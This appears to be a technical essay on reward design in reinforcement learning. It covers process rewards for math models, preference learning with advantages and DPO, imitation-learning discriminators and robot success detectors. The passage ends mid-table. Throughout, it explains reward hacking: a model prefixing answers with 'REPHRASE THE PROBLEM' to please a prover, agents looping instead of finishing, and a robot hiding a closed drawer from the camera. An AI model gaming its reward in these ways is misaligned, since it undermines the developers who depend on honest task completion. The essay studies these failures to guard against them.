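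Giving the true answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this and produced the best model, with an average of 53.3%. I would be careful with that figure, because nearly all of the lead over the other two models came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined model scored 82.5% and the others 60%. Without AMC23, the lead shrinks to about 0.6 points. On the two other base models that Cheng and colleagues tried, the advantage of combining the rewards was spread more evenly across benchmarks. Even with true answers, a run with doubled step rewards collapsed at update 365, soon after long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers began to appear.

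### Adding up logarithms

Because positive scores reward long solutions, someone might switch to their logarithms. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each added step lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the logs add up to the log of the probability that the whole solution is correct.

But the log-sum favors short solutions. Ten careful steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, have a log-sum of −0.20. Three hastier steps with a 95% chance each have a log-sum of −0.15, so they score higher. An empty solution has no steps and scores 0, the highest possible total. The log-sum is a fair way to compare complete solutions, but a training algorithm that controls their length will end up producing empty ones unless something else rewards an answer.

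Multiplying value estimates makes even comparisons between complete solutions inaccurate. If a solution has a 50% chance of success after each of five steps, its chance after the fifth step is 50%, but the product of the five estimates is about 3%.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. That's the step's advantage, and they measure it under a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. The training algorithm then gives each step the weight

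Q(under the model in training) + α × A(under the prover)

where α sets the weight of the progress term. A step that merely restates the question gets an advantage of about zero, since the prover's chances are the same before and after it.

Another experiment used the prover's Q as the reward instead of its advantage. With a strong prover, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM," followed by a restatement in capital letters, and often went on to a wrong answer. A strong prover can solve the problem from the restatement, so the restatement earns a high Q even though the model has made no progress toward a solution.

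Unlike in the failure that Gao and colleagues saw, adding steps doesn't by itself raise the reward in Setlur's set-up, because each step receives only its own score from the prover, not the scores of all the steps that follow. Setlur and colleagues note that Q and advantage would give identical results in an idealized update that considered every possible next step at once, because they differ by the same amount for every step from a given point. But real training samples only a few steps. If all of them have large positive scores, the algorithm strengthens whatever it happens to sample, and an easy opening can come to dominate before the model finds anything better. Using the advantage removes most of that noise. The problem with Q here therefore comes from how training works in practice, since Q doesn't change which policy is best.

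Why bother with a separate prover? If the model serves as its own prover, the weight becomes

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

The V term is the same for every step the model might take next, and its average effect on the update is zero, because raising some probabilities means lowering others. This leaves the original Q, multiplied by 1 + α. The model would learn the same things it learns from final answers alone, with somewhat larger updates.

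A useful prover also has to be moderately strong. Suppose one step leaves a model with a 30% chance of success and another leaves it with 10%. A prover that gets four tries succeeds 76% and 34% of the time, which doubles the gap between the steps. With 32 tries it succeeds nearly 100% and 97% of the time, and the gap almost disappears. A very weak prover fails after either step, so it doesn't separate them either. In training runs on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding progress improved test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes.

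Progress rewards are closely related to shaping. If the algorithm also credited each step with the progress of all later steps, the changes would sum to the final result minus the prover's chance of success at the start, and would add nothing beyond the reward for a right answer. The progress term affects learning because each step gets credit only for its own change.

### Where a value is the right number

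A value estimate is usually harmless as a reward if it is given only once, at the end, because nothing is counted twice. Gao and colleagues tried this with an outcome reward model and got 30.57%, almost the same as the 30.58% they got without it. They suspect that predicting correctness adds little when the answer can be checked directly during training.

A forecast of success is also the more relevant number for choosing between finished solutions. When Zhang and colleagues had each scorer pick the best of eight answers, the one with sampled labels averaged 65.9% and the one with human labels 64.9%, even though the one with human labels was better at finding errors. The difference is small, however, and taking the most common of the eight answers did slightly better than either, at 66.2%.

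Search programs use values to rank unfinished work. In beam search, a language model extends several partial solutions at once, and the program keeps only the most promising. Q suits this task because the program compares options at one moment and doesn't add up their scores. But Setlur and colleagues found that even here, ranking by Q can keep a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points from a strong position and discard one that raises it by 20 points from a weaker position. That choice would be right if the model had to finish the solution unaided, which is what Q forecasts, but the search will keep selecting among its later steps. Ranking by a mixture of Q and progress kept a wider range of approaches and matched the accuracy of Q alone with about an eighth of the computation.

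## What happens when an advantage is added up as if it were a reward?

When a program fits a reward to people's choices between short clips of behavior, the result depends on what the people judged. If they judged how good the decisions in each clip were, the fitted function is an advantage, and using it as a reward substitutes one quantity for another.

Knox and colleagues studied the use of an advantage as a reward in 2023 and found it less harmful than they had expected. The harm comes from errors in a learned advantage, which mostly affect whether the agent ever finishes.

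### Two accounts of how people choose

On the usual account, people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Researchers call a clip's total reward its partial return, because a clip is only part of an episode. With r for the reward of each step, the account predicts

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic( sum of r over clip 1 − sum of r over clip 2 )

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 4 gives 98%.

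Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. Since regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, A*, the formula becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic( sum of A* over clip 1 − sum of A* over clip 2 )

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips collect −2, so the partial-return account predicts an even split. But each step away loses 1 point and takes another step to undo, which loses 1 more, so its advantage is −2 and the clip's regret is 4. The regret account predicts that people will choose the clip moving toward the goal 98% of the time.

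Partial return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, a clip stops just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost any points so far, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return. The two measures can also differ because of luck, as when a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but also has regret because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

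Both formulas add up a number over each clip and compare the totals. So if people judge by regret, a program that uses the usual formula to fit a reward will find A* and report it as the reward. Marklund and colleagues got a value function from a similar mistake because their fitted function depended only on the state. A function of state and action can also subtract the value of the state where the step began, which leaves an advantage.

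### Why an exact advantage does no harm

With optimal advantages as the rewards, no sequence of actions can total more than 0, and an agent that always takes a best action gets exactly 0. Every state therefore has a value of 0 under the new reward, and

new Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

The action with the highest new Q is also the action with the largest advantage, which is the action an optimal policy for the original task picks.

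This result does not depend on the discount factor used in training. In the corridor, an agent that maximizes only its next reward will still walk to the goal, because staying has a negative advantage in every state and moving forward has an advantage of zero. With the original reward, every action in state 1 gives 0, so the same agent would have no reason to move.

An optimal advantage is the ordinary reward plus potential-based shaping, with the true values as the potential, so it should also speed up learning. Knox and colleagues checked this in 100 gridworlds, small maps that an agent crosses one square at a time. A standard learning algorithm improved faster with the exact advantage, or with one fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons, than with the true reward. But picking the action with the largest fitted advantage did better than all three, since it needed no further training.

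### A constant that the comparisons leave open

A fitted advantage may not have a maximum of 0 in every state. The two clips in a comparison normally have the same length, so adding a constant c to every step's score changes both totals equally and doesn't change the predicted choice. Every value of c therefore fits the data equally well, and the one the program learns is arbitrary.

In state 3 of the corridor, finishing now earns c, while staying earns c − 0.1 each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever earns a discounted total of 10c − 1.

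| Constant c | Finish now | Stay forever | Action with the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Forward |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Forward |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Forward |

Staying forever gives the highest total when c is above 1/9, the same threshold as when a constant bonus is added to the ordinary reward. The constant doesn't affect an agent that picks the largest score, because c cancels when the agent compares c with c − 0.1.

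A negative constant makes the agent favor shorter episodes. Suppose state 1 also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with no reward, so jumping through it has an advantage of −0.81. With c = −0.5, jumping totals −1.31. Walking to the goal takes three steps and totals −0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −1.36, so the agent jumps.

People's choices may contain the missing information even though this fitting method can't recover it. The 2022 paper proves that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward function whose best policies are the right ones. The program must propose a reward, work out the regret it implies for each clip, and compare those regrets with people's choices. Adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, which changes the regrets and therefore the fit. This method takes a lot of computation because every adjustment to the proposed reward changes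 all the optimal values. The paper used an approximation and tested it only in gridworlds.

Choices based on partial return can fail to show which action is better. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. People who always choose the clip with more reward will rank a win above the sure 0 and the sure 0 above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But of those two prizes, only 11 makes the gamble better on average than the sure 0. People who judge by regret would reveal the difference, because with a prize of 11 they would choose a clip of the gamble over the safe clip even if the gamble lost.

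### Loops with a positive total

A learned advantage can be off by a constant, but it can also be too high in some states and too low in others. Knox and colleagues found that the total learned score around a loop, a sequence of steps that ends in the state where it started, predicts when such errors matter. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that treats the scores as undiscounted rewards can repeat it forever and collect an unlimited amount, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent's total would fall without limit if it never finished, so it heads for an ending.

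The corridor loop that loses the least advantage is staying in state 1, which scores c − 0.081. If training doesn't use discounting, any c above 0.081 is therefore enough to stop the agent from finishing. A loop with a positive score ruins a delivery, which should end, but can help a patrol that should continue indefinitely.

Knox and colleagues compared two agents that used the same learned scores. One treated them as rewards and planned ahead, and the other picked the action with the largest score. The comparison covered 90 tiny gridworlds, three sizes of data set, clips of one or two steps, and simulated choices with and without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. The agents performed equally well in 1,005 of them. In 73 of the other 75, the loop rule correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the remaining two both agents were close to optimal. (The paper's table of predictions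 has the agents the other way around, which contradicts its own reasoning and looks like a labeling slip.)

These numbers are a weaker test of the rule than they seem. The rule came from a detailed study of 90 gridworlds, apparently the same ones used in the test, and none had more than ten squares. Nobody has worked out what causes positive loops, so a developer can check for them once the scores exist but can't predict them from the data.

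### Letting clips run past the end

One repair is to let clips continue after the episode ends. The agent then stays in a final state forever, and the program fixes its score there at 0.

Suppose that in one three-step clip, the agent starts in state 3, reaches the goal in one step and spends the other two steps in the final state. The clip totals c, because the constant can be added to only one of its steps. In another clip, the agent stays in state 3 for all three steps, for a total of 3c − 0.3. The difference is 0.3 − 2c, so the constant no longer cancels. If people choose the clip that reaches the goal as often as a regret of 0.3 implies, only c = 0 fits their choices.

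In 30 random gridworlds, adding such clips brought the largest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, and the effect was stronger with more data. The added clips greatly improved the agents that used the scores as rewards and made no noticeable difference to those that chose the action with the largest score. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Knox and colleagues are more cautious about this repair than in the first, warning that it can still leave an arbitrary bias for or against finishing.

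Another option is to subtract the largest score in each state from all the scores there, so that the maximum is 0. This removed every difference between the two agents in the 90 small gridworlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it could change the best policy if people were judging by reward. A developer who is confident that people judge by regret can pick the action with the largest score without this correction.

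Many researchers avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length, so a constant adds the same amount to every total. Knox and colleagues suspect researchers do this partly because the usual method performs so badly when lengths vary.

### Chatbots that pick the best answer

OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 learned from scores fitted to people's preferences between answers to the same prompt. In the terms used here, each clip is one step long, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the whole answer.

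Developers call the score a reward, but they don't add it up over the conversation. Training treats each answer as though nothing came after it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. That would be an odd way to use a real reward, since early answers affect later ones. The data can't justify a discount factor of 0 either, because the discount factor doesn't affect the total of a one-step clip.

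If the score is an advantage, training a chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer is the correct procedure and requires no assumption about the discount factor. In slides for the paper, Knox and colleagues hypothesize that annotators judge by regret and that engineers are applying the regret model without knowing it.

A math tutoring chatbot can give a student a hint or the full solution. An annotator who considers only the immediate benefit might prefer the solution, while one who considers what the student will be able to do next might prefer the hint. The second annotator's score already includes the later effects of the answer, as far as the annotator can foresee them, so a chatbot that just maximizes the score of each answer isn't being short-sighted.

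This reading reinterprets the algorithm without changing its code, so the success of chatbots can't confirm it. The experiments behind it used gridworlds, not conversations.

The interpretation starts to matter if a developer adds up the scores over many turns. Annotators compare answers only to the same prompt, so the fitted score can contain a different arbitrary constant for every prompt. If good answers happen to score about 3, a chatbot earns 3 for solving a customer's problem in one turn and 15 for stretching the solution over five pleasant turns. If they score about −3 instead, the chatbot gains by getting the customer to leave. It could also gain by steering the conversation toward topics where the constant is high. Exact optimal advantages would create none of these incentives, since the best answer would always score 0 and delaying a solution would score below 0.

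For longer conversations, Knox and colleagues suggest asking people to compare stretches of several turns, fitting an advantage to their choices, and still picking the answer with the largest score. The alternative is to fit a real reward through the regret formula and add it up, but they expect their gridworld method would need a significant extension to handle conversations.

The chatbot makes many choices within a single answer, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). It usually gets only one score, after the last token, so adding up the scores is harmless.

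### Training a policy directly on preferences

A different approach avoids the arbitrary constant by never fitting a separate score. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the optimal policy and its advantage determine each other:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

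where α sets the size of the bonus. Putting the right-hand side into the regret formula gives a prediction of people's choices that contains only the policy's probabilities. The program can then adjust the policy until it predicts the choices well, with no reward function and no reinforcement learning.

The constant disappears because probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose a state has two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and α is 1. Adding 0.1 to both advantages would turn the probabilities into 0.995 and 0.111, which sum to 1.105. Hejna and colleagues prove that the advantage learned this way is the optimal advantage for some reward function, however little data there is. That may not be the reward function people had in mind. With limited data, a policy that favors actions missing from the data can fit people's choices just as well as a sensible policy.

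On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. Later work, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), builds on it.

Even without the bonus for variety, these advantages would make a poor reward. The better action in the example has an advantage of log 0.9 = −0.105, not 0. An agent that added up these advantages as rewards would therefore lose reward on every step, even when acting optimally, and would have a reason to end the episode early.

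Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a popular way to train language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It also does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that it has a similar interpretation. Let π be the trained model, π_ref the model before this training, and β a number that sets how strongly training holds the two together. For each token,

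β log( π(token) / π_ref(token) ) = r + V(text after the token) − V(text before it)

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in value, which is its optimal advantage. When the advantages are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the prompt's value. The prompt's value is the same for any two answers to it, so summing rewards and summing advantages predict the same preference between them.

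The reward and regret accounts agree when two clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The derivation requires the same conditions, so the result can't settle whether people judge by reward or regret. Rafailov and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

In one example, token scores act like advantages. A model trained only on comparisons of whole summaries scored two summaries of a post about a job interview. One was accurate, and researchers had altered the other to include an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The token scores changed at the two false details and stayed about the same elsewhere.

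Rafailov and colleagues used beam search to look for summaries with a high total log-probability and had GPT-4 judge them. Keeping five candidates raised the share of comparisons the model won by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often. The researchers took this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned scores.

### Praise that depends on past behavior

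Some systems learn from a person who praises or criticizes them as they act. Treating this feedback as a reward often leads the agent to repeat a loop of actions that earns more praise than criticism. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) calls these loops positive reward cycles.

An earlier system called TAMER avoids such cycles by predicting the trainer's feedback for each action and picking the action with the highest prediction, without adding anything up. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes this as treating feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy. If that's right, a trainer should give the same action the same feedback regardless of how the agent has been behaving.

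MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. People gave feedback on each step with a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The researchers programmed the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds. In the third, it always took the same acceptable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

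The first step of the acceptable route got an average score of 9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an acceptable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. Neither a fixed reward nor an optimal advantage can explain the difference, since the step was the same each time. An advantage relative to the dog's current behavior explains it better, because the same step is an improvement for a bad dog and worse than usual for a good one. The fit isn't exact, though, because people punished the step when the dog already took the acceptable route, and it should then have scored about 0.

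The researchers' own system, COACH, treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the current policy's advantage. Praise makes the recent actions more likely, and criticism makes them less likely. As the agent adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks toward 0, which fits the observation that trainers praise less as training goes on. TAMER, by contrast, can unlearn a behavior when the praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviors.

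Adding up this kind of advantage is harmless on average as long as the advantage is updated as the policy changes. A policy's own actions have an average advantage of 0, so the advantages of the actions that follow any given action add 0 on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage.

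Even a frozen advantage would be safe to add up as a reward if it were exact and the discount factor stayed the same, because any policy's advantage equals the ordinary reward plus a shaping term. With real feedback, the scores around a loop don't have to cancel. A trainer may praise a dog for coming back without criticizing it equally for wandering off, and feedback from different stages of training measures departures from different policies.

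### How well regret describes people

The main evidence that people judge by regret comes from the 2022 study. Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten map, where a van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and took a small penalty for most moves. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people, each between two clips.

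Each account's average log loss is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which is like giving every actual choice a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret fits better, but both accounts leave most of people's behavior unexplained. In a separate, more persuasive check, among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which partial return alone can't explain.

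In training, the regret account helped mainly by needing less data. With small sets of choices, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return account, and with large sets, both always did. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons just to help the partial-return method, which did worse than random driving without them.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can learn to judge differently. They trained ten people to compare rewards and ten to compare regrets, and each group's choices moved toward the method it had learned. In an unfamiliar game afterward, only the reward training still had a measurable effect on people's choices. Even so, untrained people in that game followed regret more closely than reward-trained people followed reward.

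The wording of the question also affected people's choices. Those asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" leaned slightly more toward partial return than those asked which path they preferred. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging that. With nine people per group, I wouldn't put much weight on the size of either result. But if wording can change what people judge, a developer can't assume that every set of comparisons measures the same thing.

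These studies mostly used games without chance, where regret is indistinguishable from the change in expected return, which is the reward collected plus the change in the state's value. The two differ when outcomes depend on chance, because a good decision can turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels with random exits to the game to study this difference, but neither of their reworded questions produced a significant shift toward the measure it was meant to encourage.

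The regret account also assumes that people can recognize the best decision. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption and propose that people judge a clip by adding its rewards to their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow. A beginner at chess might prefer a clip in which a player captures a queen but allows checkmate two moves later. A program that treated this choice as based on regret would build the beginner's mistake into the advantage, while Marklund and Van Roy's method is meant to separate what people want from what they expect to happen. *SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret, assuming only that people understand what the policy they are watching is likely to do next.

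The choice of account matters because picking the action with the largest score is the safest way to use an advantage but a bad way to use a reward. If people in the corridor judged only by reward, the fitted score would be 1 for stepping to the goal and 0 for everything else. An agent that picked the largest score would reach the goal from state 3, but in states 1 and 2 it would have no reason to prefer moving forward over standing still.

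## What happens when a classifier's confidence is the reward?

A classifier outputs the probability that its input belongs to a class, such as spam, pictures of an open drawer or molecules that block a particular protein. Engineers often use that probability, or its logarithm, as the reward for producing members of the class.

Using a classifier's confidence as the reward can go wrong even if the classifier is perfect. When rewards are added up over time, a reward that is always positive favors long episodes and one that is always negative favors short ones, regardless of the task. A classifier's confidence is also reliable only on inputs like those it was trained on, while an optimizer searches for high scores on any input.

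### Rewards for passing as an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained two networks against each other: a policy that acts, and a discriminator that estimates the probability D that each step came from the expert. The policy's reward rises with D, while the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest behavior. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that if the policy acts exactly like the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step.

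Some papers define D the other way around, as the probability that a step did not come from the expert. Ho and Ermon did so, according to a footnote in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021). Anyone who copies a formula has to check which definition it uses, because mixing them up rewards the policy for behaving unlike the expert.

With D as the probability of the expert, three rewards are common.

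| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Favors at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Ending early |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Surviving |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Neither |

The last reward is the sum of the other two and equals the log-odds of D. All three rise with D, so they rank single steps in the same order, but they can favor different behavior when an agent adds them up over many steps. If D is 0.5 everywhere in the corridor, each reward is a constant, and its sign matters as it did for the constant in a learned advantage. With a discount factor of 0.9 and −log(1 − D) as the reward, finishing from state 3 gives a total of 0.69, while waiting there forever gives 6.9. With log D, jumping through the trapdoor in state 1 gives −0.69, while walking to the goal gives −1.88. With the log-odds, every route gives 0.

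A discriminator can keep rewarding an agent for loitering even after training on that agent's behavior. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5. The last move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D is 0 for the move from 2 to 1.

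Under −log(1 − D), the rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route totals 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as non-expert, but the reward can't go below zero, so the step isn't penalized and the agent can then repeat a step that has a positive reward.

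Retraining the discriminator helps only a little. An agent that loops forever still spends half its steps moving from 1 to 2, and still earns 0.69 for each of those moves. The reward for reaching the goal rises as the agent stops going there, but it would have to exceed about 34.5 to make finishing worthwhile. D would then have to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and implementations usually cap the reward to keep training stable.

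Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, make the argument more general. Suppose a perfect discriminator pays R for the expert's action and 0 for anything else. An agent one step from the end can finish and earn R, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions forever and earn

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

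which is more than R for any discount factor γ above about 0.62. If wrong actions cost R instead, as with the log-odds, alternating totals −R / (1 + γ) and finishing always wins.

### A robot that hopped without a teacher

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much a robot could learn from the sign of the reward alone. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The reward was −log(1 − D), with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot received the same positive reward of 0.69 at every step, which carried no information about the expert. It reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a program trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Staying upright is a large part of the task, so the robot can learn much of it from a reward for surviving. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned from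 its demonstrations.

The same reward failed on tasks that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as little time as possible. It had 600 human demonstrations and a trained discriminator but completely failed to reproduce what people had shown it.

Orsini and colleagues found the same bias in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Five of their ten tasks ended early when the agent did badly, for example by falling over. On those five, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst. *DERAIL* (2020) makes such biases easier to see by testing algorithms on two tasks with the same three states. The reward for each step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that prolongs every episode does well on the first and badly on the second.

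Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the bias by letting episodes continue past their end, as Knox and colleagues later did with clips. But here the discriminator scores the final state, called the absorbing state, instead of leaving its score fixed at 0. If D is 0.5 everywhere, finishing from state 3 of the corridor now earns 0.69 for the last step and 0.9 × 6.93 = 6.24 afterwards, for a total of 6.93, the same as waiting forever. If the expert finishes and the agent doesn't, D rises in the absorbing state because that state looks more like the expert's behavior, so finishing earns more.

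*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the program can't learn the absorbing state's score from recordings that omit that state. With the repair, the robot arm learned its tasks quickly. In Orsini's study, −log(1 − D) lost its advantage on tasks of varying length.

The repair works less well when an episode can end in several ways. In one of Jena's gridworlds, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. Both endings lead to the same absorbing state, so an agent that skips the red door still gets the large reward that follows the end. In such environments, agents trained with log D or a version of Kostrikov's method settled on poor policies, while agents trained with the log-odds did better. Jena and colleagues wrote that version of Kostrikov's method themselves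 and averaged only three runs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### What log-odds change

Replacing a probability with its log-odds makes the reward negative when the probability is below 0.5. A probability of 0.3 is a small positive reward, so an agent gains by collecting it repeatedly. Its log-odds are −0.85, so each repetition lowers the agent's total reward. This removes the incentive to linger in states where the classifier's probability is below 0.5, but the agent can still gain by lingering where it is above 0.5.

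A log-odds reward is also biased early in training. A new policy behaves nothing like the expert, so D is low almost everywhere and the reward is negative at most steps. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

The log-odds also have no upper limit, which can lead an agent to prefer risky actions. Suppose one action leads to a step with a D of 0.9, and another leads to 0.999 or 0.5 with equal chances. The first has the higher average probability, 0.9 against 0.75, but the second has the higher average log-odds, about 3.5 against 2.2. An agent that maximizes log-odds therefore chooses the second. Errors in D near 0 or 1 can also have a large effect on the total reward. For example, a single step with a mistaken D of 0.9999 adds more reward than four steps at 0.9 combined.

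There is a special case in which the log-odds lead back to an advantage. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds the discriminator as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

so that its log-odds are f − log π(a | s). The paper shows that at the optimum, the learned function f equals the optimal advantage, in the version of reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for varied choices. That makes f a valid reward in the environment where the program learned it. If the environment changes, however, f may go on rewarding the expert's old actions even where they no longer work.

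### Evidence of success

Many robots learn from a success detector, a classifier that estimates from camera images whether the robot has completed its task. Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 attempts to open a drawer a score of 0.9. In 900 the drawer is open, and in the other 100 the gripper hides a closed drawer from the camera. The detector is perfectly calibrated on these attempts. But if the score is the reward and blocking the view is easier to learn than pulling the handle, training will make the robot block the view more often. Once the gripper is hiding a closed drawer in 900 of every 1,000 such attempts, the score is still 0.9, but the drawer is open only 10% of the time.

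The detector scores evidence of success, so a robot can raise the score either by succeeding or by changing the evidence. Changing the evidence isn't a concern when a person only reads the score to learn what happened, because the score then doesn't affect how the robot behaves.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a way to make tricks stop paying. Their method, VICE, starts from examples of the finished task and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the robot's own attempts. As the robot improves, the classifier retrains with the latest attempts as negative examples. With equal numbers of examples and attempts, the ideal classifier's score for an image is

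share of the image among the examples / (share among the examples + share among the attempts)

If a misleading image is ten times as common among the attempts as among the examples, its score falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The reward for a trick therefore falls as the robot uses it more often.

Real successes become negative examples too. A robot that always succeeds ends up with a score of 0.5, because its images look just like the positive examples. If a fake looks the same as a success on camera, retraining lowers both scores equally.

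The method is also difficult to run. Telling success from failure is usually easier than succeeding, so early in training an accurate classifier gives nearly every attempt the same low score, and the robot has nothing to learn from. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) therefore stresses regularization, which keeps the classifier from separating success and failure too sharply. *REBOOT* (2023), which used VICE to train a robot hand, lists instability and mode collapse as common problems with such methods. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) uses VICE but also asks a person whether selected attempts succeeded. The answers add information that the robot can't change by rearranging the evidence.

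Fu and colleagues also noticed that the sum of the logarithms of success probabilities is largest when the event is likely to happen on every step, which suits balancing but not opening a drawer. For tasks like opening a drawer, where the event needs to happen only once, they maximize the probability that it happens on at least one step.

Suppose a classifier gives one robot success probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99 over three steps, and gives another robot, hovering in an ambiguous position, 0.3 at each step. The log probabilities sum to −9.2 for the first robot and −3.6 for the second, so the hovering robot scores higher. Using the probability of at least one success reverses the order, with 99% for the first and 66% for the second. But this calculation treats every step as an independent chance of success. If a detector is 5% sure that a motionless drawer is open, checking it 100 times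 would raise the calculated probability that it was open at least once to 99.4%.

### The wrong drawer

Developers now often use large vision-language models as success detectors, because one model can score many tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) shows some errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. The model gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer.

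Errors like the first can dominate training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot learning to assemble a nut collected more and more predicted reward without ever completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared several reward models and found that general-purpose ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in this way. The paper's own model more often identified the robot's failures correctly but gave it too little guidance to improve.

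A stricter threshold can help. *VLAW* (2026) accepted an attempt as successful only if the detector gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. This works if the detector gives false positives lower probabilities than real successes.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a mistake that a detector was just as sure about. The robot's task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Its initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. They then trained the policy with different rewards, including two learned reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

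| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
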